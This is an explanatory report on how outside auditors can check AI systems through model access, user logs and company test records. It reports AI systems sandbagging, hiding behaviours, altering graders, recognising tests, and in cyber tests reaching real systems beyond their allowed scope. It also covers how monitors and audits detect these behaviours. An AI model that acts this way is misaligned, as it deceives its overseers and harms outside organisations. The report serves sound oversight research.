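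A much larger comparison favours black-box tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess it. An AI agent investigated each version through ordinary chat, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. With chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. The three best black-box tools all outperformed every white-box tool. One white-box tool, which altered the target's activations to make it more honest, lowered the rate to 22.3%.

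The agents' mistakes partly explain this result. In one case, the model's hidden behaviour was to fake solutions to programming tests, and the activations pointed to competitive programming. The agents followed up with general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour. They ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger investigator might make better use of the same clues. On the models that were best at concealment, though, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

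"Black-box" access also covers more in *AuditBench* than it does on a chatbot's website. The best tools made the model continue raw text, write the user's side of the conversation, or begin its reply with words the tester had chosen, none of which an ordinary chat window allows. A developer could allow all three without revealing activations or weights, so they seem like an easy first step for a company reluctant to go further.

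There is better evidence for fine-tuning. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere had auditors look for models that deliberately underperformed on tests. The auditors misjudged most of the models, both when they could read activations and later when they could fine-tune. Yet training on a single correct example of the test task restored the full ability of every model that had been underperforming. This made it a good way to find out what the models could do, though a poor way to identify which had underperformed, because it sometimes improved the others too.

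Auditors may not need internal access if a model does not conceal its behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave an Anthropic researcher five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work without hiding it. Using transcripts from an automated tester, the researcher correctly identified all five within two hours. The tester's summaries and scores had exposed only one of the three saboteurs, and the researcher caught the other two by spending time reading the most suspicious transcripts.

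When a chatbot misquotes cancellation terms or handles a crisis badly, the failure is usually visible in the conversation. To check for failures like these, an auditor with a limited budget should probably spend it first on more and better test conversations. Internal access becomes more valuable when the auditor suspects that a model behaves differently under test, or wants to know what it could do without its safeguards.

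### Why companies object

Companies have the strongest case for protecting the weights. Bucknall and colleagues note that the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train. Anyone who obtains the weights has the core of the product and can remove its safeguards, and the company cannot make them give the weights back. Competitors would also learn from a model's architecture, training methods and data, and attackers would learn from the details of its safety measures.

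Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that auditors who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Evaluators often ask for a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, and a dishonest evaluator could misuse it. Safeguards against these risks take up skilled staff's time, which a company may not be able to spare.

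Even limited access can leak secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used the probabilities a model returned to work out details of its size and architecture. For example, a model might compute scores for 100,000 tokens from an internal list of only 8,000 numbers. However many sets of scores an outsider collects, at most 8,000 of them can be mathematically independent, so counting the independent sets reveals the length of the list.

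But companies already run some of these risks with their customers. Goyal and colleagues point out that people with ordinary API access can infer a model's characteristics, extract some of its training data, or train a rival model on its answers. A few auditors under contract, whose queries the company can record, seem unlikely to add much risk if they see only probabilities or selected activations. This argument doesn't apply to a full copy of the weights, because ordinary customers of a closed model never receive one.

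Companies also have less admirable reasons to refuse access. Casper and colleagues point out that an audit could expose poor performance or careless risk management and lead to legal liability, and Bucknall and colleagues note that secrecy about training data can help a company defend itself against copyright claims. While lobbying the European Union on its AI law in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Evidence since 2021 suggests that Google's claim holds for some audit questions but not others.

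### Access without handing over the model

Auditors also have information to protect. If a developer sees the crisis conversations that an auditor plans to use, it can train the model on them, and a good result will then mean little. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem, which arises when the model's owner and the evaluator each need information that the other wants to keep private. They find that existing arrangements rarely protect the evaluator.

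Under structured access, the model stays on the developer's servers and the auditor works through a special API. The API might return activations, calculate gradients or fine-tune a copy of the model, but it never releases the weights. Casper and colleagues call the fullest version "de facto white-box" access, since the auditor can run any analysis but can't copy the model. The developer has to build and maintain the API, and a limited one restricts the auditor to analyses its designers foresaw. A very flexible one might return enough internal numbers for someone to reconstruct the weights. The test prompts also pass through the developer's servers, so the auditor has to trust the developer not to keep them.

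Auditors can instead work at the developer's premises, on its machines. This gives them more flexibility than an API does and lets the developer control what leaves the building. On-site inspection is normal in other fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. Embedded evaluators, whom leading AI companies began to admit in the second half of 2026, work similarly. On-site work requires travel, vetting, supervision and the developer's staff time. It protects the developer's secrets better than the auditor's, because the developer owns the computers and can watch what the auditor does on them.

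OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* proposes a third arrangement, remote queries, using the organisation's own PySyft software. The developer puts the real model and data on a server and gives the auditor fake versions with the same structure. The auditor writes the analysis code, tests it on the fake versions and submits it. If the developer approves the code, the server runs it on the real model and data, and the auditor downloads only the result. For example, the auditor could learn how well a probe detects lies without receiving the model's activations.

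This protects everything except the approved answer, and it avoids the travel and hosting of an on-site visit. However, the developer has to review each piece of code, and an exploratory audit may need hundreds. The developer also learns from the review what the auditor is looking for and can reject awkward questions. An audit contract could limit the grounds for rejection and send disputes to a neutral party. Casper and colleagues suggest something similar for requests that a developer considers unsafe.

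Secure enclaves go further towards protecting both sides. An enclave is a computer chip that holds a secret key nobody can read and can prove which program it is running. Both sides first check that the program will release only the agreed results. The developer then encrypts the model, and the auditor encrypts the test prompts, so that only the enclave can decrypt them. The developer never sees the prompts, and the auditor never sees the weights. Both still have to trust the chip's design, and the program may reveal the auditor's method. Charnock and colleagues report that privacy-preserving tools like this need to become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before auditors can rely on them at scale.

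Without any of this machinery, auditors could check whether the version they are testing is the one customers are using, which providers of consumer chatbots do not currently disclose. Bucknall and colleagues suggest making this possible by giving every version of a model an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about how it works. A dishonest company could still put the same identifier on two different models, unless an enclave or a similar check tied the identifier to the weights.

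## What can users' conversation logs show, and how can auditors see them?

Conversation logs record what people have said to a model and how it replied, which an auditor can't learn even from a full copy of the model's weights. An auditor can simulate crises to test how a companion chatbot might respond to someone in distress, but needs logs to see how often people in distress write to it, what it told them, and how far into a conversation any harmful replies began. If the logs include users' ages or countries, the auditor can also see which groups of users received them.

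Logs can also reveal uses that nobody thought to test. Nicholas (2024), in *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, called the lack of such evidence the "use case information gap". AI companies let researchers probe their chatbots for harms, but didn't tell them how people were using the chatbots. For example, nobody outside Google knew how many people asked Gemini about elections, so they couldn't judge whether blocking such questions did more to prevent misinformation or to keep voters from learning about the election.

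Companies have since disclosed more about usage. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, were about emotional support, advice or companionship. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also said that inadequate replies in self-harm conversations had fallen by an estimated 65%, but it gave no starting rate, so the rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%. Outsiders have a rough idea of how common crisis conversations are, but not of how often the chatbots handle them badly, and they have to trust the companies' own classifiers for both.

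Even complete logs don't show a user's intent or what the user did after closing the app. Nicholas gives the example of a user who asks for an email demanding an unpaid debt. The text of the chat would be the same whether the user is a fraudster or is owed money by a friend.

### Finding a rare harm

Suppose the companion chatbot gives a harmful reply in 1 in 1,000 crisis conversations, the limit its maker claims, and 1 in 100 conversations involves a crisis. Then 1 in 100,000 conversations contains a harmful crisis reply. The chance that a random sample of *n* conversations contains none is (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99999, or about 300,000. An auditor therefore needs a sample of that size for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

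Reading 300,000 conversations at two minutes each would take 10,000 hours, more than five years of full-time work for one person. Finding a single case of a harm would show only that it happens. If the harm occurs in one in 100,000 conversations, an auditor who wants to estimate its rate to within about 20% needs around 100 cases, which means a sample of 10 million conversations.

Software therefore has to filter the conversations before anyone reads them. Suppose that 100 of the 10 million are harmful, and that the filter catches 80 of these and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. Reviewers then read about 10,000 conversations and find 80 cases. With a worse filter that catches only 40, they read almost as many conversations and find half as many cases, but they can't tell from the flagged conversations how many cases the filter missed. As with a judge model's missed failures, a random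 check of the unflagged conversations hardly helps, because reading 10,000 of them gives only about a 6% chance of finding even one of the 60 cases the worse filter missed.

Whoever designs the filter therefore strongly influences the result. A search for the word "suicide" will find people who describe a crisis openly but miss those who only hint at it, and the chatbot may handle hints much worse. The same problem arises if the company first picks out the crisis conversations. The auditor then has 3,000 conversations to read instead of 300,000, but depends on what the company counts as a crisis.

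An auditor can roughly estimate how many cases the company's filter missed by running a second filter that is built differently. Suppose the company's filter finds 80 cases and the auditor's finds 50, of which 40 are on both lists. The company's filter caught 40 of the auditor's 50, or 80%, which suggests a total of 80 / 0.8 = 100 cases. This works only if the two filters miss cases for unrelated reasons. If both miss cases that users only hint at, the real total is higher.

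### A companion that did not learn

Two recent studies used records that an outside tester would not normally see. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) audited Lita, a companion chatbot that they had built and deployed to nine colleagues at their Japanese consulting firm for about a month. Lita's long-term memory had three layers, which held facts about each user, patterns in the user's behaviour, and first-person notes on how Lita itself was changing. The researchers compared claims Lita made about itself with users' opinions, its source code and its write logs, which record everything the system stored in memory. They classed each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved.

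The layer for facts worked. It kept all 253 facts it had stored, and users rated Lita's recall above the midpoint of the scale. The other two layers stored new observations but never combined them with earlier ones. The software should have merged similar observations and raised its confidence in the result. To detect similarity, it split each entry into words at the spaces and looked for at least three words in common. But the entries were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words, so the software treated each entry as one long word and never found a match.

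As a result, confidence never rose above its starting value for any of the 586 entries in these two layers. When a layer was full, the software was supposed to discard the entry with the lowest confidence, but because all the entries were tied, it discarded the oldest. It lost 73.6% of its observations about users' behaviour, and it lost the most observations about the people who talked to Lita most. It kept 12 of 61 observations about the most talkative participant and 10 of 15 about the least talkative.

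An outside tester who asked Lita to recall a fact would usually have got the right answer. Users could list what Lita currently remembered about them, but not what it had discarded. Ikeda and Ishikawa say the failure was invisible in the outputs but plain from thirty lines of the write logs. They did not notice it until months after the deployment. Conversation logs alone would probably not have revealed it either, so an auditor checking a claim about memory should also ask for the write logs and the code.

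This was a first-party audit with nine users. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not compare users' ratings with their records. Lita's notes described it as changing through its conversations, but only one of the nine participants agreed. The mechanism meant to produce lasting change never ran, but even with full access, the researchers could not rule out that Lita had changed in some other way.

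### A reflection agent that pressed people to decide

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, manuscript prepared for a 2027 conference) examines a chatbot that helps young adults think about their careers. In an earlier randomised trial, some participants talked to the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, while others answered nearly the same questions on a static form. The new study set out to explain why those who used the chatbot ended up slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful about them.

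The researchers had all 17,930 messages from the trial's two rounds, the system prompt used in each round, and the participants' survey answers. Two people labelled a sample of the messages, for example as praise, advice or a challenge to the participant's thinking. The researchers then chose language models whose labels matched the human ones and had them label the rest.

In the second round, the system prompt instructed the chatbot to keep replies to one or two sentences, and 72% of replies were that short. It also instructed the chatbot not to validate everything automatically and to ask gently challenging questions. The chatbot praised participants in 52% of its messages, or about a third if brief openers such as "Great" don't count. It challenged them in 1.2%, almost the same as in the first round, when the prompt included no instruction to challenge them. The two human coders agreed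 least on the challenge label, but challenges would still be rare even with a generous margin of error.

An outside tester with simulated users could have measured the praise and noticed the lack of challenge. But without the system prompt, the tester would not have known that the chatbot was breaking an instruction. Simulations also would not have shown how unevenly the chatbot treated real people. It praised one participant in 24% of its messages and another in 73%, and it never challenged 55% of participants.

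The researchers needed surveys as well as logs to link the chatbot's behavior to participants' doubt. The chatbot regularly asked participants to settle on a goal or a next step, and when they declined, it almost always asked again. Participants who received more of these demands reported more doubt at the end of the trial, even after the researchers adjusted for initial doubt, age and gender. A one standard deviation increase in demands was associated with a quarter of a standard deviation more doubt.

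An auditor with only the logs might have reached the opposite conclusion, because participants usually sounded more certain at the end of a session than at the start. With the final survey but not the initial one, an auditor might have blamed flattery for the doubt, because participants who received more praise reported more of it. But those participants had been more doubtful from the beginning, and the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for this.

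Pressure to decide is the most likely explanation, but it is not proven. Of the 32 associations tested, this was the only one that remained significant after correction for multiple testing. It is based on 107 people and was not statistically significant in the smaller first round. Indecisive people also prompt more demands by failing to choose, and they may end up more doubtful whatever the chatbot does. Soh had led the original trial, so this was not a third-party audit, but an outside auditor could use the same method with the same records.

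### Six routes to the logs

| Route | Privacy risk | Selection bias | Who controls the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading on company premises | Auditors see intimate details, but no copies leave | Misses deleted and unsaved chats | The company holds the data; the auditor may draw the sample |
| De-identified sample | Details in the text can still identify people, and copies can leak | Misses deleted chats and any products or dates left out | Usually the company |
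| Automated summaries of grouped chats | Low, because analysts need not read individual chats | Misses small groups and whatever the summaries omit | The company |
| Donation by users | Low for donors, who consent; other people they mention do not | Favours willing and technically able users | Donors and the researchers who recruit them |
| Public dataset | High, because nobody can recall published chats | Favours people who accept publication | Whoever compiled the dataset |
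| Court-ordered disclosure | Opposing lawyers and experts can read strangers' chats | Limited to the products and dates in the order | The judge sets the terms; the company extracts the data |

Reading logs on company premises probably gives an auditor the best sample. The auditor can choose conversations at random, follow one user over several months, and run their own filter on all the stored conversations. They take away only counts and notes. But the company can watch what the auditor does, as it can during on-site work on the model.

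A de-identified sample is a set of conversations from which software has removed names, addresses, account numbers and similar details. The remaining text may still identify someone. Nepal and colleagues found no direct identifiers in their transcripts, but participants had named schools, employers and friends, so the researchers published only paraphrases of the conversations. Removing account numbers also makes the logs less useful, because the auditor cannot tell whether ten harmful conversations came from ten people or one, or see someone growing dependent on an AI companion over months. Giving each user a random code solves this, but the more conversations a code connects, the easier it is to identify the user.

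Automated summaries avoid most of this risk. Anthropic described its tool for producing them, Clio, in December 2024. A language model first summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio drops groups with too few users, since a description of a very small group might identify someone. Analysts can browse the groups without deciding in advance what to look for, so the method works well for finding unexpected uses. It is much less suited to finding rare harms, because the minimum group size can remove the cases an auditor wants. A summary such as "the user sought support after a breakup" may also omit the one sentence in which the chatbot gave dangerous advice. The company could let the auditor write the instructions for the summaries and check some of the summaries against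 the original chats.

Users can also donate their own chats. Nicholas suggests that companies add an option to share data with researchers, and notes that researchers can also collect chats through browser extensions without a company's help. He sees few privacy concerns but warns of bias, since people with the interest and skill to donate may not be typical users. The bias can be large. If 1% of users have received a harmful reply, and those users are half as likely as others to donate, only about 0.5% of donors will have received one. People with a grievance may instead be more likely to donate, which would raise the figure.

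Three thousand donors with 100 conversations each would supply the 300,000 needed in the rare-event example, though conversations from the same person are not independent. Donors can also answer questionnaires before and after using a chatbot, which made it possible to link the career chatbot's behaviour to doubt. A few thousand donors might therefore be more useful than millions of anonymous logs for studying how a chatbot affects people over time.

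Public datasets are the easiest logs to obtain. For WildChat, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities gave people free access to ChatGPT's underlying models in return for permission to publish their chats, and collected about a million conversations. Anyone can study them and check the results. But the participants used the researchers' own interface, so auditors can learn little from the data about ChatGPT's filters, memory or system prompt, and people are unlikely to discuss a crisis in a chat they know will be published.

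Some public collections lack even that consent. Slashdot's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* describes chats that a researcher gathered after users created public links to them and Google indexed them. The chats included confidential contracts and discussions of relationship problems. Many of the users probably meant to show the chat to one friend.

### The ChatGPT logs in the New York copyright case

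The largest known disclosure of chatbot logs came from a lawsuit. The *New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI in New York for copyright infringement, and sought the logs as evidence that ChatGPT reproduces their articles. On 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), the company had sampled them at random from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024. The sample excluded business customers and API users.

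In its objection to the order, OpenAI (2025) said the publishers had conceded that only 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200, might support their claim. The lower percentage matches the 1 in 100,000 rate in the rare-event example. On OpenAI's figures, the publishers' lawyers and experts would gain access to more than 99.99% of the conversations only to establish how rare the relevant ones were.

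OpenAI offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the chats that might contain the publishers' text. This would have exposed far fewer users, but the publishers would have had to depend on OpenAI's search. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Wang rejected the offer and District Judge Stein upheld Wang's decision. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) dates Stein's ruling to 5 January 2026.

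OpenAI also had relevant logs outside the 20 million. In March 2026 Wang ordered it to produce two more sets, of 78 million and 10 million logs, after removing identifying details, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these logs as "recently discovered". They predate a filter that OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, according to *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). Later conversations would understate how often ChatGPT had copied articles before the filter. An auditor should therefore ask for an inventory of everything the company stores, with dates and changes to the product, before agreeing to any sample.

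In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for withholding evidence. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accuse the company of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search them. These are one side's allegations, and OpenAI did not immediately respond, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). Even a court that can impose penalties has had trouble establishing what logs exist, and an auditor working under a voluntary contract has far less power.

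Few auditors can use this route. It requires a lawsuit, the judge decides what is relevant to that suit, and the people who read the logs are not allowed to publish them.

### The privacy objection and the contractors

OpenAI objected that the order would expose highly personal conversations to outsiders, including the newspaper's lawyers and paid consultants. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for emails or social media posts. Nearly half had discussed their health with a chatbot.

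In September 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes in full, and rate the replies, partly to make the chatbot less sycophantic. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the contractors can see a summary of the user's memories, which sometimes suggests where the person lives. OpenAI also warns, on its page about the software that removes personal details, that the software can miss uncommon identifiers.

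Anthropic told reporters that people review chats from users who have turned on a setting that allows it, and Google tells Gemini users that humans review some saved chats.

A company that pays hundreds of outsiders to read its users' chats cannot reasonably refuse auditors access because they are outsiders. It already has software to remove names, a way to show chats to reviewers, and presumably rules about what reviewers may do. Giving a few auditors the same view, under the same or stricter rules, would add little to users' existing risk.

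But the contractors' access does not show that users have agreed to let outsiders read their chats. A person who works with the chats told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. If the company has not properly told users about the contractors, giving auditors access too makes the problem worse. Constantin points to a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a company must inform people before it passes on their data, even if the recipient cannot tell who they are. Companies would therefore be wise to tell users about audits in advance, at least in Europe.

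The contractors' view would also be too limited for many audits. Contractors rate the replies they are given, but an auditor measuring how often a harm occurs has to control how the sample is drawn. Following one person over months requires linking that person's chats, which reveals more than any single chat does. Auditors also publish their findings, and someone who knows the user might recognise even a paraphrased example. These privacy risks are reasons to have software do most of the searching on the company's servers and to let auditors read only the flagged chats and a random sample as a check, but they are much weaker reasons to refuse access altogether.

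OpenAI has said it plans to encrypt messages on users' devices so that nobody else, including the company, can read them, and to rely on fully automated systems to detect safety problems. This would protect users from contractors, litigants and hackers, but it would also close most of these routes to auditors. Auditors could still test the automated systems, but to see real conversations they would depend largely on users willing to donate them.

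## Why do auditors need the company's own evaluation data?

An auditor who cannot see users' conversations can still ask for records of the company's own tests. Companies can usually test their chatbots far more than outsiders can, and the privacy objection to sharing these records is much weaker because most of the people in them are invented. However, companies normally publish only a score rather than the records themselves.

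Suppose the broadband company announces that its support chatbot answers cancellation questions with 90% accuracy. The company ran ten test conversations in which a customer asks how to leave her contract early. The correct answer is that she must give 30 days' notice and pay a £60 fee. The table shows how the same ten transcripts score under two rules.

| What the chatbot replied | Transcripts | Rule A: nothing in the reply is false | Rule B: the reply gives both terms correctly |
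|---|---|---|---|
| Correct notice period and fee | 5 | Pass | Pass |
| Correct notice period, no mention of a fee | 3 | Pass | Fail |
| "Please call our helpline" | 1 | Pass | Fail |
| Correct notice period, wrong fee | 1 | Fail | Fail |
| **Score** | 10 | **90%** | **50%** |

Both rules are reasonable. A company worried about making false statements might choose the first, while a customer who wants to know what leaving will cost would prefer the second. Readers can't tell from the published figure alone which rule the company used, but an auditor with the transcripts can apply both in a few minutes.

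The number of attempts can matter even more. If a chatbot answers a question correctly 80% of the time, and its attempts are independent, it will get at least one of five attempts right 99.97% of the time but all five right only 33% of the time. Discarding runs also changes the score. Suppose 80 of 100 conversations pass, 12 fail and 8 break off because of a technical fault. The score is 87% if the company leaves out the eight and 80% if it counts them as failures. Leaving them out is fair if the test software crashed, but not if the chatbot did, since customers would have the same trouble.

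The auditor also needs the test prompts, because some may be copied from the help page, and those are probably easier than the questions customers ask. Without knowing exactly which versions of the model and system prompt were tested, the auditor can't tell whether the score applies to the chatbot now on the website.

### What test transcripts reveal

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a test score is not trustworthy until someone has examined how the system achieved it. An agent, such as a support chatbot that can issue refunds, is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, often using tools. The logs are records of tests, not of real users' conversations. The researchers read hundreds of public logs and compared their findings with reports from testing organisations, including the UK's AI Security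 Institute and METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI.

A score can misstate what an agent is able to do. Some agents passed cybersecurity challenges by finding the answers in online blogs, and others altered the code that graded them. Errors can also lower scores, as when a scoring bug led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one benchmark. Even an accurate score may be a poor guide to real use, since software maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark. A score can also conceal harm, because two customer-service agents may both fail a task when one gives up and the other refunds more than double the correct amount.

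In one test, the AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. A count of how often the model retrieved the data would not have revealed this serious harm.

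Kirgis and colleagues' most detailed evidence comes from τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which a language model plays an airline customer. The agent has to talk to the customer, look up and change records in a database, and follow a written policy. The usual measure is the share of tasks the agent completes on every attempt, here five out of five. The average across 13 models was 20.8%.

The researchers gave judge models the full transcripts and the official answers, but not the benchmark's verdicts, and asked which attempts should have passed. They then checked every task by hand and found that 25 of the 50 were flawed. In nine, the official answer contradicted the policy the agent had to follow. Another eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had errors in the database or the grading. On the remaining 25 tasks, the average score was 40.0%.

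These figures imply that agents averaged only about 1.6% on the flawed tasks, so hardly any agent could complete them reliably. The researchers began with tasks that almost every agent failed, so they were probably more likely to notice errors that lower scores than errors that raise them. The fair correction may therefore be somewhat smaller. But another group had already found many of the same flaws.

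The transcripts also showed a weakness that the overall score hid. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Thirteen tasks is a small sample and both models are old, but a company choosing between them by score alone would have missed a difference that matters when real customers argue.

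Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks would not remove the need to read transcripts, because no designer can foresee every shortcut an agent might find. Another objection is that judge models also make mistakes and are expensive to run on long transcripts. The researchers reply that spotting a particular behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the whole task, and that reading a few transcripts closely is worth more than additional runs. Their reply is more convincing for refunds, which a judge can compare with a written policy, than for replies to people in distress, on which even clinicians often disagree.

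Companies have reasons to keep transcripts private. Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well from memory, a problem called contamination. Transcripts can also contain trade secrets, such as the instructions and tools a company has built around its model. Kirgis and colleagues recommend that companies redact sensitive details and give independent evaluators controlled access, so that the transcripts don't have to be public.

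Controlled access deals with contamination fairly well, because questions that a few evaluators read under contract don't spread across the internet. Redaction is a harder problem, because Kirgis and colleagues themselves say that an evaluator needs the full instructions to judge whether an agent cheated, and the company may want to remove those same instructions. The company could avoid much of this conflict by letting evaluators read the unredacted text on its own premises.

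Evaluators also need to know whether they have all the relevant transcripts, and sometimes the company doesn't know either. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed some relevant transcripts. Staff discovered the omission in August while assembling material to share with METR, and the missing transcripts contained a fourth incident.

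Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but Anthropic designed the search and its own model did the final review, so an outside auditor would want to run a different filter on at least a sample of the transcripts.

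### What evaluators should disclose about themselves

Transcripts don't show who chose the tests, how long the evaluators had or who paid them. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard way to disclose this context, either in a separate document or as part of an existing report. An audit card sets out the reasons for the evaluators' choices, the assumptions they made and the limitations of their work. It also covers six topics:

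- the evaluators' expertise and background
- what they tested and why, and what would make the results out of date
- how they ran the tests and interpreted the scores
- their access to the system, and their computing power, time and funding
- how they were chosen and paid
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can report errors

The researchers drew up this list from 25 earlier papers and refined it after interviewing ten experts, including people who design evaluations, write reports on them or study policy. Separately, they scored how fully 20 reports on advanced AI systems covered each topic. The reports were published between 2023 and early 2025, some by developers and some by outside testers.

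Eighteen of the 20 reports acknowledged limitations, but only seven stated what access or other resources the evaluators had. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a test that found nothing was thorough or rushed. Only three reports covered how evaluators were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those three mostly described the people the AI was compared against rather than the evaluators. No report stated what would make its results obsolete.

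Staufer and colleagues scored only what the reports disclosed, not how good the tests were. Reporting may also have improved since early 2025. An audit card can itself be wrong if an evaluator overstates its independence, or if a company gives the evaluator a different version of the model from the one named on the card. Cards are therefore most useful when someone can compare them with contracts and test records.

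### Models that recognise a test

Even complete records may describe behaviour that users never see, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently as a result. This is called evaluation awareness. An implausibly neat story, or a question that no customer would ask, might be enough for the model to recognise the test.

In one test cited by Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and "should intentionally answer incorrectly". In another case, it considered underperforming but answered honestly, so this did not affect its score. An auditor would need the model's written reasoning to notice the second case, and probably to understand the first.

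Suppose the companion chatbot recognises 90% of simulated crisis conversations as tests and handles all of those well. In the other 10%, and with real users, it gives a harmful reply 1% of the time. The measured failure rate will be 0.1%, which is the limit the company claims, but the rate among real users will be ten times higher.

Access to the reasoning would help, but perhaps not much. If the chatbot mentions its suspicion in half of the conversations that it recognises as tests, the auditor can set aside those conversations, which make up 45% of the transcripts. The failure rate in the rest is 0.1% / 0.55, or about 0.18%, still far below the true 1%. A model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, so the auditor can't assume that it took the remaining conversations for real ones.

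This problem weakens both companies' tests and outsiders' tests, but in different ways. A company may have trained the model on situations similar to its tests. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Outside auditors can write tests that the model has never seen, but they usually know less about how people use the product, so the model may recognise their tests more easily.

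A model can also behave worse when it treats a situation as unreal, because it may take risks it would otherwise avoid. In the four cybersecurity incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. So auditors can't assume that real behaviour is always worse than test results suggest.

Auditors can base tests on real conversations so that the model is less likely to detect them, and can check the results against a sample of users' logs. Fine-tuning can't replace these steps because it shows what a model can do, not how it responds to someone in crisis when it doesn't detect a test.

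### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. In the section on misalignment, which roughly means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. If Anthropic is wrong, it expects that its safeguards, which include automated monitoring of how its own staff use the models, would probably limit much of the harm. The section is mainly about use inside the company because Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from customers' use less likely.

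On 20 October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which the reviewers describe as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions. These are the kinds of details that belong in an audit card.

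METR had used more evidence in some earlier reviews. Anthropic supplied non-public evidence, in writing and in conversation, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). When METR (2026) reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it could also use its own measurements of the model. METR had much wider access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, than it had in October.

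The October reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. Capabilities are growing quickly, so this reason for confidence might not apply to a more capable model with the same training and safeguards.

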